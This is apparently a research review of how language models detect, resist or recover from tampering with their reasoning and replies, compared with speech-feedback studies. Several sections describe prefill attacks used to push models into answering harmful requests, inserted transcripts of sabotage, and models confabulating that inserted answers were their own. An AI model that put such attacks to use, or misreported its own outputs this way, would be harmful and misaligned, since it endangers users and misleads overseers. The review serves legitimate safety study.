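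Adding a phrase that expresses doubt after an edit helps models recover from some edits much more than others. When von Recum and colleagues appended "Wait" after editing a model's reasoning on the logic problems, majority robustness rose by 20.5 percentage points for an unrelated opening inserted at the 10 per cent mark and by 7 to 11 points at later marks. It rose by about 1 point or less for wrong steps and false facts, partly because most models already recovered from these. Yang and colleagues appended "But wait, let me think again" and saw the largest gains, 15 to 34 points, for wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

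### The same error in the model's turn and the user's

The model-swap experiment varies who wrote the reasoning, while Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* varies whether an error appears in the model's own turn or the user's. Tsui found that models without training in long reasoning corrected errors much less often in their own turn than in the user's. In reasoning models, the gap was small and sometimes reversed. On altered school mathematics solutions, one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 91.6 per cent of the time with the error in its own turn and 88.9 per cent with the error in the user's.

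Training seems to explain much of this. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in post-training data. The typical example contained none in ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent, although most of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The models could evidently already correct many of these errors, but had not learned to interrupt their output to do so.

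Inserted errors may also make the blind spot look larger than it is in ordinary use. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made naturally into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A model may be unable to recognise its own mistake wherever it appears.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) distinguished openly rejecting an error from getting the answer right. They put a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. In tests where Llama-3.3-70B had previously let the error pass, it never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87 per cent of cases when the claim also appeared in a block labelled as memory. With another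 model, Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the reasoning helped very little, so the memory label did more than draw attention to the error.

Final answers improved much less, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Counting only right answers would therefore have missed most of the label's effect, and counting only explicit rejections would have missed many recoveries.

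### Where the comparison with the voice breaks down

A speaker who compensates has a continuous target, such as a particular pitch, so the response has a direction and a size that researchers can convert to a gain with the comparator equation. Reasoning has no such scale, because a false step has no opposite for the model to produce and many different arguments lead to the same answer. Majority robustness of 60 per cent means that on 60 per cent of the problems the model usually recovers, not that it moves 60 per cent of the way back on each.

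The model can also disregard the edited step and solve the problem afresh, because the question is still in its context, whereas a speaker holding a vowel cannot go back to the beginning of it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these possibilities by altering one step in a 9-billion-parameter model's correct reasoning. On school mathematics, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5 per cent of cases, openly corrected the step in 1.6 per cent and followed the error in 3.9 per cent. On a harder set of reasoning tasks it followed the error in 41 per cent of cases, although a check by human annotators suggests that this figure is too high.

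Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the replies, and tried different wordings of its instructions. The wording did not affect the share of errors counted as followed, but it did affect how the other replies were divided between silent and open recovery. Depending on the wording, 4 to 89 per cent of those replies were counted as silent recovery. Reported rates of how often models "notice" an edit may therefore depend as much on a study's definition of noticing as on the models' behaviour.

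Recovery was also less common on tasks that were harder for the model, as one would expect if it were solving the problem again or checking the step against its knowledge, though either process would work equally well on reasoning the model had not written.

Open and silent recovery may be different responses rather than stronger and weaker forms of the same one. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) varied the size of an error, how strongly the context suggested that errors might occur, and how much evidence for the correct value came before it. Changes that made open recovery more common made silent recovery less common, and vice versa. A single recovery rate adds the two together, so it could stay the same while a model shifted from mostly open to mostly silent recovery.

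## Asking models whether their text was altered

A model that recovers from an edit may not know that someone made one, and the obvious way to find out is to ask it. Cywiński and colleagues made an early, informal attempt in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, posted online in November 2025. According to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Cywiński's group edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

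### Arguing against a model's preferences

To keep models from disowning text just because it was offensive or out of character, Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn. They collected 1,527 of these questions, worded each in seven ways, and kept for each model only those it answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences. Eight models had enough of them to test.

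Wang and colleagues inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. To score resistance, they had a second model judge whether the final answer had moved away from the inserted position. To score detection, they told the tested model that someone might have inserted text into its output. Without reasoning first, the model had to answer "me" if it had written everything or "not me" if it hadn't. They asked the same question about unaltered output to measure false alarms.

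When the text argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of insertions, depending on where they were. It never flagged unaltered output. Wang and colleagues combine the two rates into balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent, however many of the trials are altered. For altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a hit rate of about 35 per cent and no false alarms, for a score of 67.6 per cent.

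That score probably understates how well the model could detect tampering, because balanced accuracy is lower when a model is reluctant to say "not me". If the model's true rate of false alarms were 0.1 per cent, for example, its d′ would be about 2.7, and a model with the same sensitivity but no such reluctance would be right about 91 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that evidence of tampering varies smoothly from trial to trial, so it would be wrong if a third of the insertions were blatant and the rest undetectable.

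Changing the question gave results that fit the first explanation better. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose to 96 per cent. That score requires a false-alarm rate of at most 8 per cent, so the model can't have reached it just by saying "not me" more often. Under the strongest elicitation that Wang and colleagues tried, the model detected 95 per cent of these insertions, although it nearly always cited a visible formatting tag around the reasoning when explaining its answer. Fabricated earlier turns remained harder to detect, with balanced accuracy rising from near chance to around 70 per cent when the model could reason first or was told how prefilling works.

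The other seven models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 per cent of altered reasoning and 66 per cent of inserted openings even with the basic question, and its false-alarm rate was at most about 4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. These comparisons are approximate because each model had different stable preferences and so answered different questions.

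### Resistance without detection

Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6 per cent of trials with altered reasoning, more often than it flagged the alteration. The table shows how often its answer about whether its text had been altered did not match its behaviour when the inserted text opposed its preference.

| Where the text was | Flagged when asked | Flagged, but followed | Not flagged, but resisted |
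|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | About 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models, three places and two directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. But half the models almost never flagged anything, so there was little variation in detection to correlate with resistance. Detection and resistance were related on individual trials in at least one condition. The figures for altered reasoning imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about two-thirds of the insertions it flagged and fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

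It isn't clear that recognising the insertion caused the extra resistance. The question came after the model had finished its answer, so a model that had already changed sides could see that the end of its reply contradicted the beginning. It might have worked out from this that someone had interfered.

In about 40 per cent of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted answer, it gave its preferred answer without acknowledging the inserted one. More often it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". After an inserted turn in favour of a manicured lawn, it chose the wildflower garden and wrote, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued", although it had never given that answer. Some of the speakers in the word-exchange experiment similarly explained that they had been correcting a slip they hadn't made.

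The gap between resistance and detection widened when Wang and colleagues used questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 per cent of alterations to its reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell to 52.7 per cent, close to chance. In one trial, an inserted passage stated that waking a niece for school was immoral. The model reversed this verdict but attributed it to its own first response, which it described as "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

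Resistance seems to depend mainly on whether the model disagrees with the text. In all eight models, including the four that almost never flagged anything, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. Opus 4.5 also resisted less on questions where its preference was less consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same. A model could produce this pattern by answering the question again, much as reasoning models can solve a problem again after an edit. Resistance is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring than what we see when a speaker corrects a vowel that any listener would accept.

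### Rating the same conversations

To compare models on the same material, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections and created versions in which they replaced one assistant turn with text from another source. Fourteen models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a given turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

Ratings allow a measure that doesn't depend on where a model draws the line between "altered" and "unaltered". The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible rating cut-off. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation.

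Suppose a model rates two altered turns 80 and 40, and two unaltered turns 50 and 10. The altered turn has the higher rating in three of the four altered-unaltered pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the model called a turn altered only when its rating exceeded 90, it would miss both alterations and have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, even though its ratings tend to be higher for altered turns.

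Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.76, Opus 4.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to find the replacements less suspicious than the originals.

A high score shows that a model can tell when one turn doesn't match its neighbours, which a careful human reader could also do. The scores don't measure whether a model recognises its own text, because the original turns came from the public collections and the tested models hadn't written those either.

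The models rarely used this ability unprompted, and fewer than 1 per cent of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, an unrelated passage about the software LangChain replaced an assistant turn. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn 100 out of 100 for suspicion when asked, but did not mention the change when it continued the conversation.

### Warned models and edited reasoning

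Napa and colleagues returned to the chain of thought with four newer open-weight models: gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The material came from three sets of difficult questions, two covering a range of subjects and one of competition mathematics. Across their experiments they used six edits:

- inserting an irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the reasoning
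- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all the text supplied to the model
- substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem

In the main tests, Napa and colleagues edited half of the reasoning passages and warned the models that someone might have changed them. In one version, the model received a finished chain of thought and judged whether it had been altered. In the other, it received the first half of one and reported any suspicion as it continued reasoning. In earlier tests without a warning, the models didn't comment on the edits.

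Even with a warning, accuracy was usually just above 50 per cent, and often not significantly so. Half the passages were altered, so accuracy here is directly comparable with balanced accuracy. Models often failed to detect that the second half of their reasoning was missing, or that another model had written all of it. Accuracy was generally no higher when models judged the edits while still reasoning than when they judged them afterwards.

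A deletion leaves only the model's own text in its original order, so no foreign word conflicts with an earlier prediction. The only clue is that the reasoning stops too soon, so it is not very surprising that models miss deletions. Substituting another model's reasoning tests more directly whether a model recognises its own text, and the poor results on that test are evidence against self-recognition.

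The samples were small enough that the tests could have missed a modest ability. With 200 questions, a score has to differ from chance by about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant. The mathematics set had only 30 questions, so its scores have to differ by about 18 points.

In a separate test, Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted, deleted or paraphrased one step, and asked them to find it. On one of the broad question sets, the models located deleted and paraphrased steps less than 10 per cent of the time. They located inserted steps more often, from 42.5 per cent of the time for gpt-oss-120B to 89.5 per cent for Qwen.

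The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which had nothing to do with the problem. When a language model instead wrote a sentence that was relevant but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy at detecting insertions during reasoning fell well below chance. Models occasionally found subtler edits. Kimi once located a deletion because its reasoning had gone through the answer options in order and jumped from G to I.

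In the conversations that Wang and colleagues studied, by contrast, good detection went with poor localisation. Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC but was among the worst at listing the foreign sentences, while GPT-4o-mini was below chance at detection and the best at listing them. The scoring may partly explain this. In most altered conversations the whole turn was foreign, so a model that listed nearly every sentence would do well, while one that listed only the most suspicious sentence would do badly.

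### The model's own reasoning and another model's

Napa and colleagues tested whether models detect edits better in their own reasoning by repeating two of the edits, the irrelevant insertion and the deleted second half, on reasoning by a different model. They told the tested model that the text came from elsewhere. On the question set they analyse most closely, none of the four models did significantly better with its own reasoning, and gpt-oss-120B and Kimi did slightly better with the other model's.

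Napa and colleagues conclude that detection rests on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. Their results support this for the edits that models caught. The results are weaker evidence that models have no special access to their own text, because such access probably wouldn't have helped much with either edit. Any reader can see that a sentence about the rainforest doesn't belong in a statistics problem, and a deletion at the end adds no foreign words for the model to recognize. The comparison could also have missed a real difference of up to about 10 percentage points. A better test would use an edit that only the original writer could recognize as abnormal.

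Von Recum and colleagues also found no clear advantage for a model's own text. They measured recovery rather than reports, so the two results support each other with evidence from different behaviours.

### Why detection rates differ so much

*Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by some members of Wang, Africa, Souly and colleagues' team, described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets. Some of the apparent disagreement between Wang's study and Napa's comes from the choice of models. The high detection rates in the preference experiment came from Claude models, while the open-weight models there did as poorly as Napa's. Napa and colleagues suspect that proprietary models would do better, but they could not insert text into those models' reasoning.

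The material matters even within a single model. Wang and colleagues also showed models complete transcripts, some their own and some by other models, and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. These are the balanced accuracies with the original wording of the question:

| Model asked | Software repair | Everyday chat | Other tasks carried out with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
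| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Opus 4.5 did well only on software repair, the one kind of transcript where GPT-5.2 scored below chance. A model with a stable ability to recognise its own text should score more consistently across tasks. Some of the variation may come from unrelated clues, such as leftover formatting tags and whether the task had succeeded.

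The prompt's wording has equally uneven effects. A detailed explanation of prefilling raised Opus 4.6's score on software repair from 54.3 to 86.3 per cent. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its score on the same transcripts from 80.0 to 52.2 per cent, although reasoning had helped it in the preference experiment.

Changing the question can also reverse a model's apparent answer about the same text. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefilled openings to get ten open-weight models to answer harmful requests. They then asked the models either "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" or "Did anyone tamper with your response?" On requests where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25.3 per cent of the prefilled replies as intended.

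Qwen3-14B claimed only 12.7 per cent of its prefilled replies, compared with about 87 per cent of its unaltered ones. By this measure, it seems to recognise most of the attacks. But when Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, it almost always answered no, even when they had prefilled it. The two answers are compatible if the model treats the harmful reply as its own mistake.

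One weakness of asking about intention is that a model can answer from the content of the reply. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can infer that it didn't mean to fulfil one. When the inserted opening was harmless and unrelated to the request, the Qwen models said they had intended prefilled and unaltered replies at almost the same rate. Two of the Gemma models still distinguished them, so harmful content doesn't explain every result.

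Nguyen and colleagues trained models to answer the question about intention correctly, which widened the difference between unaltered and prefilled replies in all six trained models with at least 8 billion parameters. The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. On that question, Llama-3.1-8B's difference fell from 12.7 percentage points before training to between 0 and 5.3 points afterward.

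Models may also favour one answer whatever the evidence. Cetoli avoided direct questions because earlier work had found a bias towards "yes". Opus 4.5 and the Qwen models had the opposite bias in these experiments and rarely reported tampering. In one test, Wang and colleagues inserted turns where the assistant took seriously harmful actions, such as sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of those transcripts, but there were no comparable transcripts of its own to show how often it would have disowned genuine ones.

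### Models these studies did not test

The newest models in these experiments include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the low detection rates they found may not hold for current models. Anthropic reports that its newer Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility here means that inserted text can lead a model into bad behaviour, which is closer to a lack of resistance than to a failure of detection.

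Limited access to models restricts what outside researchers can do about this gap. Wang and colleagues checked 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a sentence placed in the model's turn. Fabricating an earlier turn is easier because it only requires changing the conversation history, which is how they were able to test GPT-5.2. They recommend that developers measure prefill awareness themselves before releasing a model.

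## What models compare when they judge their own output

When a model says that it did not write something, the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to think of a food and starts its reply with "Haggis is". The model might compare those words with its internal states from before the reply, which favored pizza, and find a mismatch. It might reread the question and work out from scratch that it would have said pizza. Or it might judge only whether the words sound like its usual writing.

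A model comes closest to self-monitoring in the narrow sense when it checks its output against a stored intention, because it computed that intention before the words appeared. Recomputing what the model would have said requires only the question and a copy of the network, while recognising a familiar style requires only the text and some experience of the writer.

Researchers can test for a stored intention by changing the model's earlier states while leaving the words unchanged. The model's answer should stay the same if it depends only on the words, but may change if it also depends on the stored states. The test may not distinguish a stored intention from an answer recomputed from the question, because a transformer recomputes using the question's cached keys and values, which are also stored states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a spectrum from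 states close to the raw words to states that represent the planned answer.

### A word planted in the model's past

Lindsey first published the best-known test of this kind in October 2025. A Claude model read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and had to say at once what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.

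Lindsey then ran the same exchange, but while the model read the sentence, he added a pattern representing "bread" to its hidden states at every token, in one layer at a time and at strengths from 1 to 16. To find this pattern, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words.

With the concept in place, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the forced word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. In the "bread" example, the reason was so odd that the model began to back away from it, but in another example the model defended its reason confidently. Lindsey counted both kinds of reply as accepting the word.

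He measured how often the model called the forced word an accident, using 50 random pairs of sentence and word. He compared trials with no planted concept, trials in which the planted concept matched the forced word, and trials in which it was another random word. The model called the word an accident less often when the planted concept matched it, so disturbing the activations was not enough to make the model accept the word as its own. The model could still repeat the sentence when asked, which suggests that the planted concept had not overwritten the text.

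Lindsey found no similar effect when he planted the concept after the forced word, during the question about whether the word was an accident. If the model had accepted "bread" just because the concept was active when it answered, planting it then should have worked too.

Among the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The smaller effects are less certain because Lindsey reports each model's largest drop across all the layers and strengths he tried. With 50 pairs per setting, the best of many settings would usually show some drop by chance. He did make the test stricter by measuring the drop from whichever baseline had the lower rate of "accident" answers.

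### What the planted concept could have changed

The words were identical in every condition, so the model could not have been judging by the words alone. But Lindsey planted the concept on the sentence, not at the point where the model chose its answer. The model might have read the sentence as related to bread and then, when questioned, worked out that "bread" was a reasonable response. This recomputation from altered evidence would lead the model to accept "bread", just as a stored plan to say it would.

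The effect peaked slightly over halfway through the network, which is a clue to what the model compares. In another experiment in the same paper, Lindsey made the same request but let the model answer freely. There, planting a concept about two-thirds of the way through the network worked best at getting Opus 4.1 to name a related word, but planting at that layer did not make the model accept a forced word.

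This is hard to explain by simple recomputation. If the model judged "bread" by working out what it would have said, a change that led it to say "bread" should also have led it to accept "bread". A stored intention explains it little better, if that means the prediction that determines the next word. The model may instead check the forced word against an earlier, vaguer representation, perhaps of the intended topic.

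Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" could check whether a model's output matches what it intended. An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry information between positions. The head's query would represent the word that appeared and its key would represent the word the model intended, so the strength of attention between them would measure how well they agree. Lindsey did not trace the circuit, so this remains a candidate explanation.

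The planted concept may also have changed the answer without changing anything the model treats as an intention. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, explains that Morris and Plunkett call this "causal bypassing". The intervention produces a report that looks accurate, but it does so without acting through the state being reported.

Asking a model whether it detects a planted thought gives some protection against this because, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a concept such as "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having had a concept planted. The forced-word test lacks that protection because the model is judging the same word that was planted. Anything that made "bread" seem more fitting in that conversation could have changed the answer. The null result for late planting reduces this worry but doesn't remove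 it, because a concept planted at the sentence may work differently from one planted at the final question.

### Replacing the question in the cache

G. and Lindsey changed stored states in a different way, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the paired requests about haggis and other topics from their entropy experiment. They told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. It had to answer the question, analyse its response for signs of prefilling, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

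The two requests in each pair had the same number of tokens, so G. and Lindsey could overwrite the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other request and leave the model's answer unchanged.

In one version, Llama freely chose a food and, without interference, correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. When G. and Lindsey replaced the cached "Think of a food" with the cached "Describe haggis", Llama reported a prefill that never happened. They induced this false report in all eight subject areas, counting an area if the change worked from at least one starting point. When they made the change from the first token of the answer, it worked in five of the eight.

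In the reverse version, they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open-ended request, and Llama detected it. When they then replaced the cached request with "Describe haggis", Llama no longer detected the prefill. They ran this test in the five areas where Llama reliably detected short prefills. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

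### Why a late change matters

G. and Lindsey delayed the replacement until Llama had finished its answer and was starting to analyse it. By then, the model had computed all the states for its answer while attending to the original question. If it had detected a mismatch at "Haggis is" and only retrieved that result later, the result would have been stored in the answer's states, which the replacement couldn't affect. But the verdict still changed, so Llama must have compared its answer with the states at the user's tokens after the analysis began.

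Unlike the verdict, the entropy effects in the same paper appear as the model reads each word, without anyone asking it a question. G. and Lindsey therefore checked whether the verdict used the same internal signal. They measured how the replacement changed what the attention layers passed on, then separated the part of that change along the directions that represent surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect.

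This is fairly strong evidence that the difference between the two cached requests does not affect the verdict through the surprise signal. But it covers only the directions G. and Lindsey had found, and a model could represent a mismatch in other ways. Surprise might also contribute to the verdict through a pathway that the replacement did not change.

Llama's own explanations are a poor guide to what it compared. In one example, it detected a prefilled description of a colour and wrote that the opening was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". It had been instructed to look for unnatural phrasing and changes of style, so it may have given the kind of reason the instructions suggested. Style cannot explain the cache experiments, where the verdict reversed while every word of the answer stayed the same.

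### Whether the stored state is an intention

G. and Lindsey say that the states at the user's tokens store the model's intent. These states certainly represent the question, though, and the comparison may need only the question. After the replacement, the model has an answer about pizza and stored states from a request to describe haggis. Even a reader who had never planned to write about either food would find that answer odd. In the reverse version, "Haggis is" becomes an ordinary start to the reply. Llama may have compared its answer with its interpretation of the user's question.

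The word "intention" has another problem. The same request always produces the same states at the user's tokens, so those states cannot record a choice that the sampler makes later. Suppose a model names pizza in 45 out of 50 replies to "Think of a food" and sushi in the other five. If the model checks its answer against the states at the request, which are the same all 50 times, it might disown the sushi even though nobody altered the reply.

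These states can hold a leaning towards some answers. Llama's chat model does seem to have one, since it repeatedly chose the same few topics. But the experiment doesn't show that the verdict depends on that leaning. A cleaner version would take the replacement states from another open-ended request that doesn't name haggis but makes the model favour it.

Lindsey's forced-word test does better here because the question stays the same and only the planted concept changes. Its weakness is that the experimenter supplies the concept, so the model never formed the plan itself. The two experiments have different flaws, and together they are good evidence that models consult earlier states when they judge their output, but weaker evidence that those states are plans.

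### Direct access or inference

Even when a model's report depends on its internal states, the model may have inferred what happened from indirect signs. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied this using 821 concepts and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that a researcher would plant a thought on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

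The models often detected a change without identifying the planted concept. Neither model reported a planted thought on unaltered trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" more than 85 per cent of the time at some layers and strengths. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers planted the concept only while Qwen read the prompt, it detected the change about as often as before but named the concept much less often.

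This helps explain why *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no case in which that model met Lindsey's strict standard for planted thoughts, which requires the model to name the concept as well as detect it.

A model might use "probability matching" to detect a change to its activations without identifying what was added. With "bread" added to its activations, the model assigns higher probability to text about bread and lower probability to an ordinary prompt. It could then infer from the improbable text that something is wrong, without any access to the change itself.

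Lederman and Mahowald at first thought they had evidence for direct access. While planting a concept in a model, they showed it a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that other model had a planted thought. When they planted the concept at early layers, the model said yes much less often than when they asked it about itself. They took this to mean that the model was detecting its own state.

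They later lost confidence in this reading. The version about another model used a much longer prompt, and when they wrote similarly long prompts about the model itself, detection at early layers fell too. A short prompt about another model made "yes" answers much more common, though often still less common than a question about the model itself did. Some of the gap therefore remains, but it depends heavily on wording. At many other layers, a model with a planted concept was about as likely to report one in another model as in itself.

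The forced-word test needs the same control, which Lindsey's comparison conditions don't include. A researcher could plant the concept "bread" and ask the model whether another speaker had meant to say the word. If the model said yes, the planted concept would have made the word seem plausible in general, rather than specifically intended by the model.

The forced-word test is also easier than naming a planted concept, because the word is on the page and the model only has to judge whether it fits. People likewise recognise names they couldn't recall. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, in *Latent Introspection*, the cache kept enough information to pick the planted concept out of a list, even after the planting had stopped. They add that this doesn't show that the model uses the information when it reports on itself.

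### A direction for "self"

A model can't use a stored intention to recognize its own text in a new conversation, because it no longer has the states from the original one. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied this case by showing the model summaries and continuations of articles, along with the original instructions, and asking whether it had written the text.

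The chat model had a modest ability to recognise its own text. When shown one text at a time, it gave its own version a higher probability of "yes" than the human version in 52 to 66 per cent of pairs, depending on the collection. The lowest figure was not significantly above chance. The base model, which had no chat training, scored 48 to 50 per cent. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like.

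The model may have learned the style of chat assistants in general. In a test with pairs of texts, it could distinguish its own writing from that of other AI models, but much of this ability came from differences in length. When all the texts were equally long, it mostly couldn't tell its own writing from that of other assistants, though it could still tell it from human writing.

The model would have identified its own text more accurately by recomputing how surprising each text was and choosing the less surprising one. In one collection, its own text had lower perplexity (a measure based on average surprisal) than the human text in 99 per cent of pairs, so this method would almost always have given the right answer. But the model's judgements correlated only weakly with perplexity, at most 0.16 in any comparison. That is good evidence that this small model was not using its own predictions,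 though it doesn't show that larger models ignore theirs.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the signal the model was using. They compared activations for its own texts and human texts that it had classified correctly, and found a direction in the hidden states that separated the two. Adding this direction in layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim any text as its own, and subtracting it could make the model disown any text. Removing it at layer 16 cut claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent.

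They also applied the direction only to the text being judged, and not to the position where the model gives its answer. This "colouring" changed which text the model said it had written. The direction therefore affects how the model reads a text as well as which answer it gives.

The label "self" may be too broad for this direction. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technically complex. The direction could represent "sounds like a helpful assistant", which for this model is nearly the same as sounding like itself. However, adding the direction in open-ended conversations made the model more likely to use itself as an example, which is some evidence for a broader meaning.

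Models probably use different methods to judge their own output in different tasks. Style can't explain the forced-word result, because a single noun such as "bread" has almost no style, and a stored intention can't explain how a model recognises its own summary in a new conversation. This difference in methods may partly explain why detection rates vary so much with the material and the wording of the question.

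### How this compares with speech

Some much simpler systems have a clear comparator. Wu and Xiao either forced a signalling agent to send a message it did not intend, and echoed that message accurately, or let it send the intended message and corrupted the echo. Both changes raised the agents' tendency to speak at the next step by the same amount, 0.141. An agent that compared the echo with the message it had actually sent would have found no mismatch in the forced case. When the researchers removed the echo, the response to a forced message disappeared, so most of the agents needed both an intention and an echo to respond this way.

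The forced-word and cache experiments partly match the comparator account, because the model's judgement depends on whether the output fits an earlier state. But a speaker's comparator runs without prompting and starts to adjust the voice within about 150 milliseconds, whereas Llama seems to make its comparison when someone asks for a judgement. Llama's surprise signal is closer to the speaker's automatic response, but it reacts to text from any source.

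The inferential account fits the models' reports. Models seem to weigh whatever evidence is available, including their earlier states, the question and the style of the text, and the reasons they give can be wrong. After researchers planted "bread" in its earlier states, Claude gave reasons for a word it had never chosen, much as Lind's speakers did for "green".

Lind changed only what speakers heard, which was often enough to fool them, whereas Lindsey's models usually rejected the forced word until he also changed their earlier states. This might mean that Claude relies more on its earlier states than human speakers do on theirs. But Lind inserted plausible slips, while Lindsey inserted random words and asked the model directly whether the word was an accident. A fairer comparison would force a model to say a word it could easily have chosen, then ask only what it had said.

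## Confounds that carry over from speech experiments, and new ones

A model that disowns a forced word may be reacting to something that came with the alteration, such as an unusual format or a leading question. Speech experiments have similar problems, and some of their controls also work for models.

### Traces of the apparatus

Equipment that alters a voice also delays it. Kim, Wang and Max (2020), in *It's About Time*, measured the delay for Audapter, a popular program for shifting formants. Most studies that used it had reported delays of 10 to 15 milliseconds, but those figures covered only the program's processing time. The audio interface, which converts sound to digital form and back, added as much as 15 milliseconds more.

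This delay is shorter than the 50 milliseconds at which delay starts to disrupt speech, but speakers may notice it. *An Investigation of Compensation and Adaptation to Auditory Perturbations* gives 30 milliseconds as the threshold for noticing and reports a delay of about 15 in its own experiment. If the 15 milliseconds doesn't include the interface's delay, the true delay could have been close to the threshold. An unmeasured delay also makes speakers seem slower to respond than they are, because they hear the shift later than the researcher thinks.

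The remedy is to record the microphone and headphone signals together on a second computer and measure the delay between them. Sreedhar and Daliri got their figure of 18 milliseconds this way, and *Sensorimotor learning during synchronous speech* reports 12 milliseconds using the same method.

Covering the speaker's natural voice also has side effects. *Modifications of auditory feedback and its effects on the voice*, a review, describes two of the best known. People change their voices when they hear noise (the Lombard effect) and when they hear themselves amplified (the sidetone effect), so researchers need the same noise and volume on unaltered trials. Ronayette and colleagues had a similar problem with their lip tubes, which raised the first two formants by about 5 per cent before any alteration began. The two tubes differed by only about 1 per cent, so comparing them largely cancelled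 the effect.

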